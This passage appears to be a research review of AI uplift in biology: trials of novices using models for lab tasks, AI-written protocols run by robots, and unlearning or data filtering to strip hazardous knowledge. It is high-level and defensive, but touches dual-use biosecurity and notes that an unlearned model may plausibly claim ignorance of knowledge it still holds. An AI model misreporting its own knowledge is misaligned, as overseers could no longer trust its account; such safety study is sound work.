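The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea while at UVA (Turner, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, 2026), argued that science relies on know-how from practice and tradition as well as on explicit methods. Olvera applies the idea to AI in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire by practicing with a mentor. A model that answers in text could therefore do very well on a written test and still be unable to give novices the skills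 they lack.

The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with AI kept watching videos throughout the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text does. But participants compared YouTube with each model separately, so their ratings do not show that it helped more than all the models together.

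The results for individual tasks are harder to explain by a lack of hand skills. If that were the whole problem, AI should have helped most with work that people can do at a desk. Instead, the clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful technique. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group at assembling DNA, although that task begins with decisions people can make on a computer. Active Site also lists help with tasks involving tacit knowledge among the signs that AI was useful.

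To the extent that hand skills were the obstacle, novices who do their own laboratory work would not succeed much more often with a higher-scoring AI model. Benchmark scores could still predict the UVA results well, because professionals will carry out the students' protocols.

### How firm is the barrier?

Some biosecurity researchers think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a protection against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented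 failure takes years. They accept expert judgement as a real barrier, but not basic laboratory skill.

Their evidence is mainly the number of people who have learned such skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a biological engineering contest. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast someone would learn alone.

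The Active Site trial is a better test of that, because participants had 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, without a teacher. In the control group, many people picked up basic techniques in that time but few managed the longer tasks, which roughly matches SecureBio's estimates.

In a RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey go further than SecureBio. According to Turner's summary, they want to drop the presumption that tacit knowledge is necessary for making biological weapons. They break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, each of which a model might be able to explain in words. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned difficult chemistry from online sources. His case shows that someone without training can do this, but it doesn't show how many people would fail.

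Donoughe, who until recently led SecureBio's AI group, gives another reason for doubt in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. According to the essay, the group's studies have found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes the opposite view to SecureBio, though not in direct reply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* rejects the idea that tacit knowledge consists of tips that someone could write down. Scientists may not realise that one of their habits is essential to an experiment, so they cannot mention it. A team may also know things that no single member fully knows. In one Soviet case, a factory received detailed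 instructions and samples for a weapon designed elsewhere, but still needed five years and a visit from the designers to produce it.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the RAND paper, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words, so any tip that a model can explain no longer counts as tacit. The two sides are also discussing different work. The Soviet factory was producing a weapon on a large scale, whereas SecureBio mostly discusses protocols that one person could follow in a laboratory, so its estimates seem more relevant to the standard experiments in the UVA study. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that written instructions always need adapting to local equipment and materials, and the UVA students will be writing for a laboratory that many of them may never have seen.

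### Wrong advice

The most informative new evidence is an analysis published in November 2026 by Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND. They studied the AI group's conversations with the models, reconstructed a timeline of each person's work, and checked the participants' laboratory notebooks.

Rodriguez and colleagues began with a step that requires no hand skills. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set that Active Site supplied, and a suitable method for joining them. The researchers picked this step because later success depended on it and the notebooks showed what participants had chosen. They also expected a model with enough context to choose correctly.

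Many people in the trial requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis looked at requests, which suggested that people had chosen well. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the right pieces. Only 12 produced the right DNA, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

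| People in the AI group who | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| also chose a workable method | – | 29 |
| produced the right DNA | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, whereas the original count implied a success rate at the bench of 21%. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, most (31) made their last attempt with an unworkable plan, and the other 17 with a workable one.

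The 41% figure is probably somewhat high. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench even with the right one. Those people might even have failed more often than the others, since someone who plans carefully may also work carefully.

The conversations show that bad plans often came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed wrong sequences and wrong materials in the models' answers. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

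Wrong advice is a better explanation for why AI didn't help with this task than for why so few people succeeded. The control group worked without a model, yet its success rate was only slightly higher. If bad advice had been the main cause of failure, the control group should have done much better. It seems more likely that beginners find the task hard to plan, and that the models of 2025 did not make it easier.

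Benchmark results had given little reason to expect the lack of laboratory success, since models did well on the LAB-Bench cloning questions that Laurent and colleagues discuss. But those questions included the necessary information and a list of possible answers, whereas participants in the trial had to supply the information and had no list of options to limit the model's mistakes.

This explanation is the most encouraging one for people who build benchmarks, because a more realistic test of the same decisions could predict laboratory results better. SecureBio builds such tests, so the explanation also suits its interests. However, the notebook counts do not depend on anyone's opinion of benchmarks, and they are strong evidence that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

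### How people used the models

A good model may also be of little help to someone who uses it badly. The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some people barely used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Many participants never uploaded an image.

People who used the models more were not detectably better at cell culture. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). The first estimate suggests a benefit, but both results are compatible with a moderate benefit or some harm.

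The comparison is also hard to interpret because participants chose how much to use AI. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask questions than someone whose cells are thriving. Heavy use could therefore be a sign of trouble, which would hide any benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues conclude that using a model well may take more skill than participants gained from practice and the four-hour training course. That is plausible, but the figures on heavy use support it only weakly.

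Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. The AI users may have been learning that the models were often wrong.

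Users who know that a model is often wrong still may not know which answers to reject. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hindustan Times it was a paradox that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The UVA students' training should help them recognize bad advice.

A large medical trial found a similar gap in a task that required no manual skill. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), people with AI did no better than those who used other sources, such as a web search, even though the models excel at tests of medical knowledge. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and its answers tended to mix good and bad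 recommendations. Diagnosis differs from laboratory work, but the trial shows that poor communication alone can prevent people from benefiting from a model's knowledge.

If communication is the main obstacle, researchers cannot predict laboratory results from benchmark scores without also accounting for the user's skill, because the same model will help some users much more than others. Donoughe similarly argues that measuring a model alone can mislead, and wants researchers to study the person and the model together.

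### Questions that a novice would not ask

Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but Hong and colleagues point out that people still treat the scores as a guide to how useful a model will be to novices. A well-written question already contains some of the expertise needed to answer it, because the writer knows which observations matter and what to call them. A novice might report only that an experiment "didn't work" and not know what to ask next.

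The transcripts provide some support for this explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much less well than 2026 models do. A benchmark with only clear questions would have missed this weakness.

Wording cannot be the only problem, though. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had the experts' wording and still did much worse than the best model alone on several tests.

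When wording is the obstacle, a benchmark will overstate a model's usefulness most for people who don't know the subject's vocabulary. The UVA students should know much of it, so their results may follow the benchmark scores more closely than complete beginners' results would.

### What newer models may have changed

Wrong advice and badly worded questions are probably smaller obstacles than they were in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had serious consequences in the trial. In May, Torres also had the impression that newer models were less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. By then the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the VCT, well above o3, one of the models in the trial.

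Models still make serious planning mistakes, as their low scores on Benchling's cloning test show. Sivakumar and colleagues found that these failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. The models tended to miss problems that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for, and the team concluded that experts still need to review the plans. Benchling's tasks were deliberately difficult, though, and Active Site had simplified its DNA task, so a newer model could do much better in a repeat of the trial than the Benchling scores suggest.

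Better advice does less to remove the need for hands-on skill. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have produced the right DNA instead of 12. That would have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to about 32%. Even under these optimistic assumptions, most people would not have produced the right DNA, and completing the core tasks would also have required success at cell culture and virus production.

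The transcripts cannot show whether better advice would have had this effect, because no participant tried to act on the newer models' answers. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer, ignore it or carry it out badly. The transcripts also do not record everything that people saw and did at the bench, so it is often impossible to tell which of several mistakes ruined an experiment.

Only new trials can settle these points, and Active Site planned a follow-up for 2026. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether AI gives more help to people with laboratory experience or to people who are especially good at using the models.

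## Do AI-written protocols work when they are carried out in a laboratory?

AI-written instructions have worked in several laboratories, mostly for routine jobs and often after the model had received error messages or failed results. As in the UVA plan, novices did none of the practical work; professionals or robots did it. None of the published studies also tested instructions written by people without AI for the same task, so they cannot measure uplift.

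### Routine work

In one *ABC-Bench* task, an AI agent must write code for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that measures and moves small amounts of liquid. The code must make the robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The agent can search the web and test its code in the manufacturer's simulator. Software then marks the code and gives partial credit for details such as the right volumes and equipment.

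Nine human experts averaged 0.20 out of 1 on this task. The weakest of the eight models averaged 0.51, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten of their runs. The experts had a relevant PhD or similar industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours and could not use AI.

The experts' low average does not mean that they would usually fail to join the DNA by hand, because some of them made programming mistakes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* identifies coding as the area where models most consistently outperformed people. The benchmark's designers also suspect that the experts would have done better with early feedback.

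In June 2025 the team tried the task on a real robot with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface and the positions of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. When the code would not run, the assistant gave the model the exact error message and the model corrected the code. All three attempts produced the right DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

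This is a real laboratory success, but the task was easy. The kit's manufacturer had written the underlying protocol and supplied the DNA to be inserted, which it includes so that customers can check that the kit works. The model mainly had to turn a reliable protocol into commands for a robot. There were also only three attempts, and a method that works just 37% of the time would succeed in all three about once in 20.

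The model did better on the real robot than in the simulated test. *ABC-Bench* suggests this is because the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas the assistant kept sending the code back until it ran. A benchmark score can therefore understate what a model achieves with someone who reports its mistakes, even if that person adds no expertise.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that gives AI more of the planning. Its AI agents write a protocol, convert it into robot code and revise it after a failure. A person describes the goal and answers questions about the available materials and equipment. In one experiment, ProtoPilot planned 16 small changes to the DNA encoding two harmless proteins, and sequencing confirmed 15 of them.

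A longer project to build four pieces of DNA went wrong twice. Each time, ProtoPilot identified a likely cause from the results and changed the plan, and the researchers eventually obtained all four pieces. A project like this would count as a failure if the UVA team judges only the text that a student hands in. The announcement doesn't mention letting students revise a protocol after seeing the laboratory results.

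### Improving on existing methods

OpenAI has run two projects that aimed to beat an established method. In the first, *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes to a common procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. Scientists carried out its suggestions and gave it the results. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and used fixed prompts so that people would not steer the model towards good ideas.

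The scientists tested 44 reactions for the first of the procedure's two stages over five rounds, and 13 versions of the second stage in one round. Together, the best versions produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA. The change to the second stage improved the result 36-fold by itself, compared with 2.6-fold for the change to the first. OpenAI describes the successful change to the second stage as "unexpectedly simple".

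Three repeat experiments support the final figure, but the earlier measurements were less reliable because the scientists had tried each version only once. When they retested the best eight from the first stage, many showed smaller improvements. This is expected after picking the highest of many single measurements, because some of them were high by chance. Signature Science will face a similar problem if it tries each protocol once. Chance should affect the AI and web-search groups roughly equally, but it would still make some individual protocols look better or worse than they are.

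OpenAI also compared the results when human scientists and a robot carried out one of the early AI-modified protocols. It outperformed the standard procedure by a factor of 2.39 for the scientists and 2.13 for the robot, but the robot obtained only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. One protocol's advantage over another can therefore stay similar when a different operator carries them out, even if the absolute results change a lot. If the UVA team defines success as a minimum yield, the same protocol might pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

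The standard procedure is a good baseline for measuring how much the method improved, but it cannot show whether GPT-5 did better than a biologist would have done with the same number of attempts. A large improvement in one measure also does not necessarily make a method better for everyday use. OpenAI does not expect the new first stage to compete with the simplicity and robustness of existing methods for most purposes.

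The second project, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026), was much larger. It aimed to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture, and Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory tested the mixtures and returned the results. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the full report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The team tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more of it per litre.

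Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the laboratory's machines, and GPT-5 produced designs within limits that the staff set. It therefore did not write protocols in the sense that the UVA students will. Software rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't carry out, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed.

It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Partway through, Ginkgo's staff improved two of the main ingredients, and the team gave the model internet access and the paper describing the previous best method. Results improved sharply after these changes were made together. The $698 figure comes from that earlier paper, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the saving. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test showed visible amounts of only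 six.

### What the UVA design adds

| Study | Who wrote the instructions | Who carried them out | What counted as success | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ABC-Bench* laboratory test | A model, from a manufacturer's protocol | A robot, with a human assistant | The right DNA | Nothing |
| OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | A model, changing a standard procedure | Scientists; a robot in one test | More correct copies of DNA | The standard procedure |
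| Smith and colleagues | A model chose the mixtures; staff wrote the robot protocols | An automated laboratory | Lower cost per gram of protein | A published result |
| Jiang and colleagues | An AI system, with a person answering its questions | Robots, with human help | The right DNA | Nothing in the laboratory |
| UVA School of Data Science (planned) | Students, with a model or web search | Professional scientists | Criteria not announced | Students with web search only |

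Every feature of the UVA team's planned design has a partial precedent except the control group, which would work without AI. Scientists have carried out a model's suggestions before, and experts have judged protocols without knowing their source.

The UVA study also has students, rather than specialists, use the model for laboratory work. In the published studies, specialists set up the task and made sure the model received the information it needed. A student may leave out an important detail or copy a mistake that a specialist would notice, but may also improve the model's answer. The published results are therefore a poor guide to what the students will achieve.

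### Why a plausible protocol can fail

Experts reading a protocol can check each sentence against what they know, but many faults lie in how the steps fit together. To build a test, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, took sound protocols and introduced four kinds of fault: a wrong value or material, a missing step, a contradiction between two distant steps, and an instruction too vague to follow. They made 2,000 faulty protocols for the final test and designed each change to look plausible in context.

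Contradictions in a protocol are easy to miss because each part can be reasonable on its own. A protocol might call for ten samples and, two pages later, list materials for eight. A missing step is even harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. An expert may also give a good mark to a protocol with vague instructions, such as "add an appropriate amount", because the expert already knows the amount, even though someone else could not follow it.

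People make these mistakes without AI too. Li and colleagues included real errors from protocols that student teams wrote for the iGEM competition. Troubleshooting can add new errors, because a change that fixes one step may spoil another. Sivakumar and colleagues similarly say that a correct change to a published protocol has to fit both the scientist's earlier choices and the steps that follow.

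A protocol written as computer code can still run without errors and carry out a useless experiment. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 once converted units incorrectly, and the design still passed the software's checks. The laboratory then filled a whole plate, a tray with hundreds of small wells, with mixtures that contained only two of the ingredients GPT-5 had meant to add, and they made no protein. Smith and colleagues found only two seriously flawed plates out of 480, but GPT-5 was filling in a tightly controlled form, which left much less room for error than students will have when they write a protocol from scratch.

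In tests by Jiang and colleagues, general-purpose models scored between 77 and 86 out of 100 for the quality of their robot code, but no more than 35% of their programs passed the checks needed to run on the machine. The UVA students probably face less difficulty than this gap suggests, because a robot may stop when the code gives the wrong name for a plastic tray, whereas a scientist would pick up the right one.

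### Expert ratings and laboratory results

No published study seems to have compared human experts' ratings of a set of protocols with the results of carrying out those same protocols. Several studies have collected both expert ratings and laboratory results, but for different work.

In *BioMARS 2.0*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 376 AI-generated protocols, and experts reviewed the scores. Protocols from the team's system, which first builds a plan from the scientific literature, scored on average 14.5% to 20.9% higher than those from a simpler method, depending on the underlying model. The team evaluated these protocols only as text. Its laboratory experiments tested other parts of the system, such as its ability to choose better conditions for growing cells.

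Jiang and colleagues had three laboratory scientists rank protocols from seven AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. ProtoPilot came first in about 71% of the rankings. The scientists agreed only moderately, scoring 0.495 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Because their rankings differed, they cannot all be good at predicting which protocols will work.

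The same team found a correlation of 0.93 between its automated marking and the scientists' preferences across the seven systems, and concluded that the marking is a reliable substitute for expert judgement. That may be true, although seven systems is a small sample. However, the correlation does not show that either the experts or the automated marker can predict laboratory success. Testing that would have required carrying out some of the low-ranked protocols as well, and the team reports laboratory work only for ProtoPilot.

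The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the Ginkgo project, where the reviewer was an AI model. In the first three rounds, a second model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to choose which to run. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Results also kept improving in the next two rounds, when the team stopped scoring and chose at random among the designs that passed the software's checks.

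This is only weak evidence against trusting a reviewer's score. Smith and colleagues say they could not establish whether higher scores went with better designs. Because the team used the scores to select designs, the laboratory probably tested few of the worst, which would make any relationship harder to see. The improvement without scoring coincided with better ingredients and internet access, which may explain it. The reviewer was also judging plans for mixtures, so human experts might do better or worse with written protocols.

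The UVA team should be able to measure how well experts' scores predict laboratory results more precisely than it can measure the effect of AI, because it can use protocols from both groups. If it gets one protocol from each of 150 students and finds a correlation of 0.3 between the scores and the results, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.44, which is enough to distinguish a modest relationship from none. But this depends on a fair number of protocols failing. If the students did as well as ProtoPilot did with its 16 DNA changes, only about nine of the 150 protocols would fail, and the team would learn little about whether experts can spot a bad one.

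## Can risky knowledge be removed from a model without making it less useful?

In the second part of the funded project, Hartvigsen and Agarwal will test whether they can remove risky knowledge from a model "without breaking what makes it useful", as Turner told the UVA School of Data Science. The team has not published a method for this work. It has not named the model, the knowledge it wants to remove or the tests it will use.

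Earlier research offers three main approaches. Developers can leave risky material out of the training data, use unlearning to try to remove the knowledge after training, or edit the model's response to particular facts or situations. In each case, they need to measure how much of the targeted knowledge is gone and how well the model still does at everything else, especially ordinary biology.

Both investigators have mostly worked with existing models. This suits a university team, because training a frontier model from scratch costs far more than this grant. But changing a model usually requires access to its weights, the numbers set during training, and most leading companies keep these private. The team will probably need an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a developer's cooperation, so the model they change may differ from the one the students use.

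### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge relies on a single test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The current version is smaller, with about 1,270 biology questions according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Specialists wrote questions about topics close to the dangerous knowledge and removed anything they considered sensitive, so researchers could share the test safely.

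Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method called CUT, which trains the model further on two kinds of text. When the model reads hazardous text, CUT pushes its activations (the numbers it calculates internally) towards a pattern associated with being a novice. When it reads ordinary text, CUT penalises any change from the original activations. Training minimises the sum

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

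where the first term measures how far the model still is from the novice pattern, the second measures how much its handling of ordinary text has changed, and α sets the balance. A larger α protects general ability better but may leave more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

The researchers tested CUT on two open-weight models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (weights). MMLU is an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench measures conversational ability.

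| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench rating | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. If Zephyr guessed at random whenever it didn't know an answer, it knew about 54% of the biology answers before unlearning and about 6% afterwards. The best of three older methods reduced its biology score only to 45.2%, and lowered its MMLU score more.

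The MMLU average understates how much a virology student would lose. Scores on college biology held up, but those on introductory virology fell sharply. With 57 subjects, even a 30-point drop in one would lower an equally weighted average by only about half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT removed too much. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

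These results are old and come from small models, but researchers still use such models. *Distinguishable Deletion*, from May 2026, describes Zephyr-7B as the standard model for WMDP experiments. Success with a small model is weak evidence of what would happen in a frontier model, which has learned far more biology.

### Why some knowledge is harder to remove

Agarwal's research may help to explain why unlearning works unevenly. Aikyam Lab's *Publications* lists GNNDelete, a 2023 unlearning method for models that learn from networks of connected items. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could predict which knowledge would resist removal.

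They looked at circuits, the internal connections that contribute most to a particular answer. They first identified some examples that a model unlearned easily and some that it didn't, and traced the circuits behind each group. They then scored any new example by comparing its circuit with those two references:

difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / [(1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard)]

Here s_easy and s_hard are the circuit's similarities to the easy and hard references. A circuit with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 would score 0.25, towards the easy end of a scale from 0 to 1. Hard examples tended to depend on longer pathways that ran closer to the model's final output.

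The scores helped predict how well unlearning would work. On average across four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 61.1 out of 100 for an easy set of examples, 57.8 for the standard set and 43.7 for a hard set. Trying to remove the hard set also lowered the scores for both retained material and general knowledge by 2.4 points compared with the standard set.

If risky biology resembles the hard examples, the UVA team could remove less of it and damage more of the model's other knowledge. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether it does, because the examples came from 400 questions about invented authors, with a second test on film recommendations. Invented authors have few connections to anything else a model has learned, but virology has many, so real biology may well be harder to remove.

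Agarwal also studies whether explanations of models are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really reached its answer, or merely plausible to the reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which Agarwal co-wrote, is about this difference in language models' explanations of themselves. According to Aikyam Lab's *Trustworthy AI*, neither further training nor editing a model's activations can guarantee accurate reasoning. After unlearning, a model may plausibly claim not to know something that it still holds, so its own account is poor evidence of what it has forgotten.

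### Editing particular answers

GRACE, Hartvigsen's method for storing corrections in an added module, leaves the model's own weights unchanged. As Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues explain in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), each correction has a key, a value and a radius. The key records the model's activations when it made the mistake, and the value leads to the right answer. For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input falls within that key's radius, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise, the model processes the input as usual.

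In one test, GRACE made 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model. The model's score on the edited questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96 out of 1, while its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Ordinary further training on the same corrections raised the score on the edited questions to 0.82 and lowered the original test score to 0.56. GRACE used only 137 keys for the 1,000 edits, because similar corrections could share a key.

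That is impressive for corrections, but removing a body of knowledge is a different task. GRACE leaves the original knowledge in the weights and changes the output only for inputs near a stored key. A wider radius around the key covers more ways of asking a question but also affects more unrelated inputs. This is a problem for dual-use biology, where a vaccine researcher's question might lie close to a dangerous one. In a talk, Hartvigsen described letting dermatologists edit the AI models they use, which is also a case of experts fixing errors. Other researchers have tried editing methods for unlearning, and *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists incomplete removal and damage to unrelated abilities among the concerns.

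The investigators' closest published work to the new project is probably *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), from Hartvigsen's group. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, which shrinks a model so that it takes less computing power to run. They measured unlearning with the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP.

Editing and unlearning worked well together, except with one crude unlearning method that badly damaged the model. Compression, however, often made unlearning less effective, and the result could depend heavily on which was done first. Since developers compress nearly all the models they deploy, a method that works on the full-size model may be less effective in the version people use. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that models with similar MMLU scores could differ greatly in how well the changes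 had worked. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost only its risky knowledge.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids having to find and remove knowledge afterwards, but it requires training a new model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, with and without documents on dual-use biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

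The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology material when the questions came without a list of options, and they showed little loss of general ability. The general tests included high-school and college biology, but O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap so much with WMDP. One of these was the subject in which Li and colleagues had found the most damage. The models were also fairly weak by design, because the researchers stopped increasing the training once the unfiltered version could answer half of WMDP's biology questions.

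Removing a whole document from the training data because of one passage also discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, because the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

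On medical text, their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one 30th. The figure of 7,000 appears to be an extrapolation, since the models they trained spanned only about a hundredfold range in computing power. But the token-filtered model also did badly on other medical tests. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Its multiple-choice scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

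The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. However, medicine may be easier to separate from biology than dangerous virology is from useful virology, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked.

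People can sometimes recover knowledge that a developer has removed, and filtering seems to resist this much better than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training, and Rathi and Radford report a similar advantage. The newest work combines removal with active suppression during training. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported in *DETER* that, in a model with 1 billion parameters, this made medical knowledge over 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did.

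Researchers are also testing filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of filtering. Earlier work on a biological model had no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody could tell how much difference the filtering made.

### Can useful and dangerous biology be separated?

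Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thinks the dangerous part of biology is small enough to control. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), testimony to the US Congress, states that knowledge relevant to biological weapons "does not encompass all of biology". Pannu wants security controls on a narrow set of biological data and compares them with existing limits on access to genetic and health records, which scientists accept while still doing rigorous research.

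The opposing argument is that even a narrow set of risky knowledge has legitimate uses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that making vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. If so, even a method that removed only the knowledge needed for weapons would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

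Each argument seems right about a different kind of knowledge. A developer can plausibly remove a set of specific facts. General skills are much harder to remove selectively, because someone who can find the mistake in a protocol for a harmless organism can use much the same reasoning on a dangerous one. The UVA students will write and repair protocols, so they will mostly rely on these general skills. Removing risky facts might leave a model just as helpful for their tasks, but that would also limit how much protection the removal could offer.

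Roland and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by giving different users different versions of a model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into it. The developer can then switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for approved virologists. The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language in a model with 800 million parameters. Switching off a module gave results close to those of a separate model trained without that material. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module removed more of the targeted ability as size increased, while other abilities declined only slightly. Providing five versions took about a fifth as much computing as training five filtered models.

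In an earlier test on children's stories, a model with the relevant module turned off did as well on one excluded type of story as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. For a separately filtered model, the figure was 65%. Both could still write much of such a story, presumably because most of the language is common to all stories. Virology also shares a good deal with the rest of biology, so a model can infer some of what its developer left out.

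GRAM has to be part of the model's original training, so the UVA team could not add it to an existing model. In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested the simpler arrangement of giving the public the model after unlearning and giving approved researchers the original. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a protected database when trusted users use it. All these arrangements depend on someone deciding fairly and quickly who counts as trusted, which would burden students and small laboratories.

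### What a lower score means

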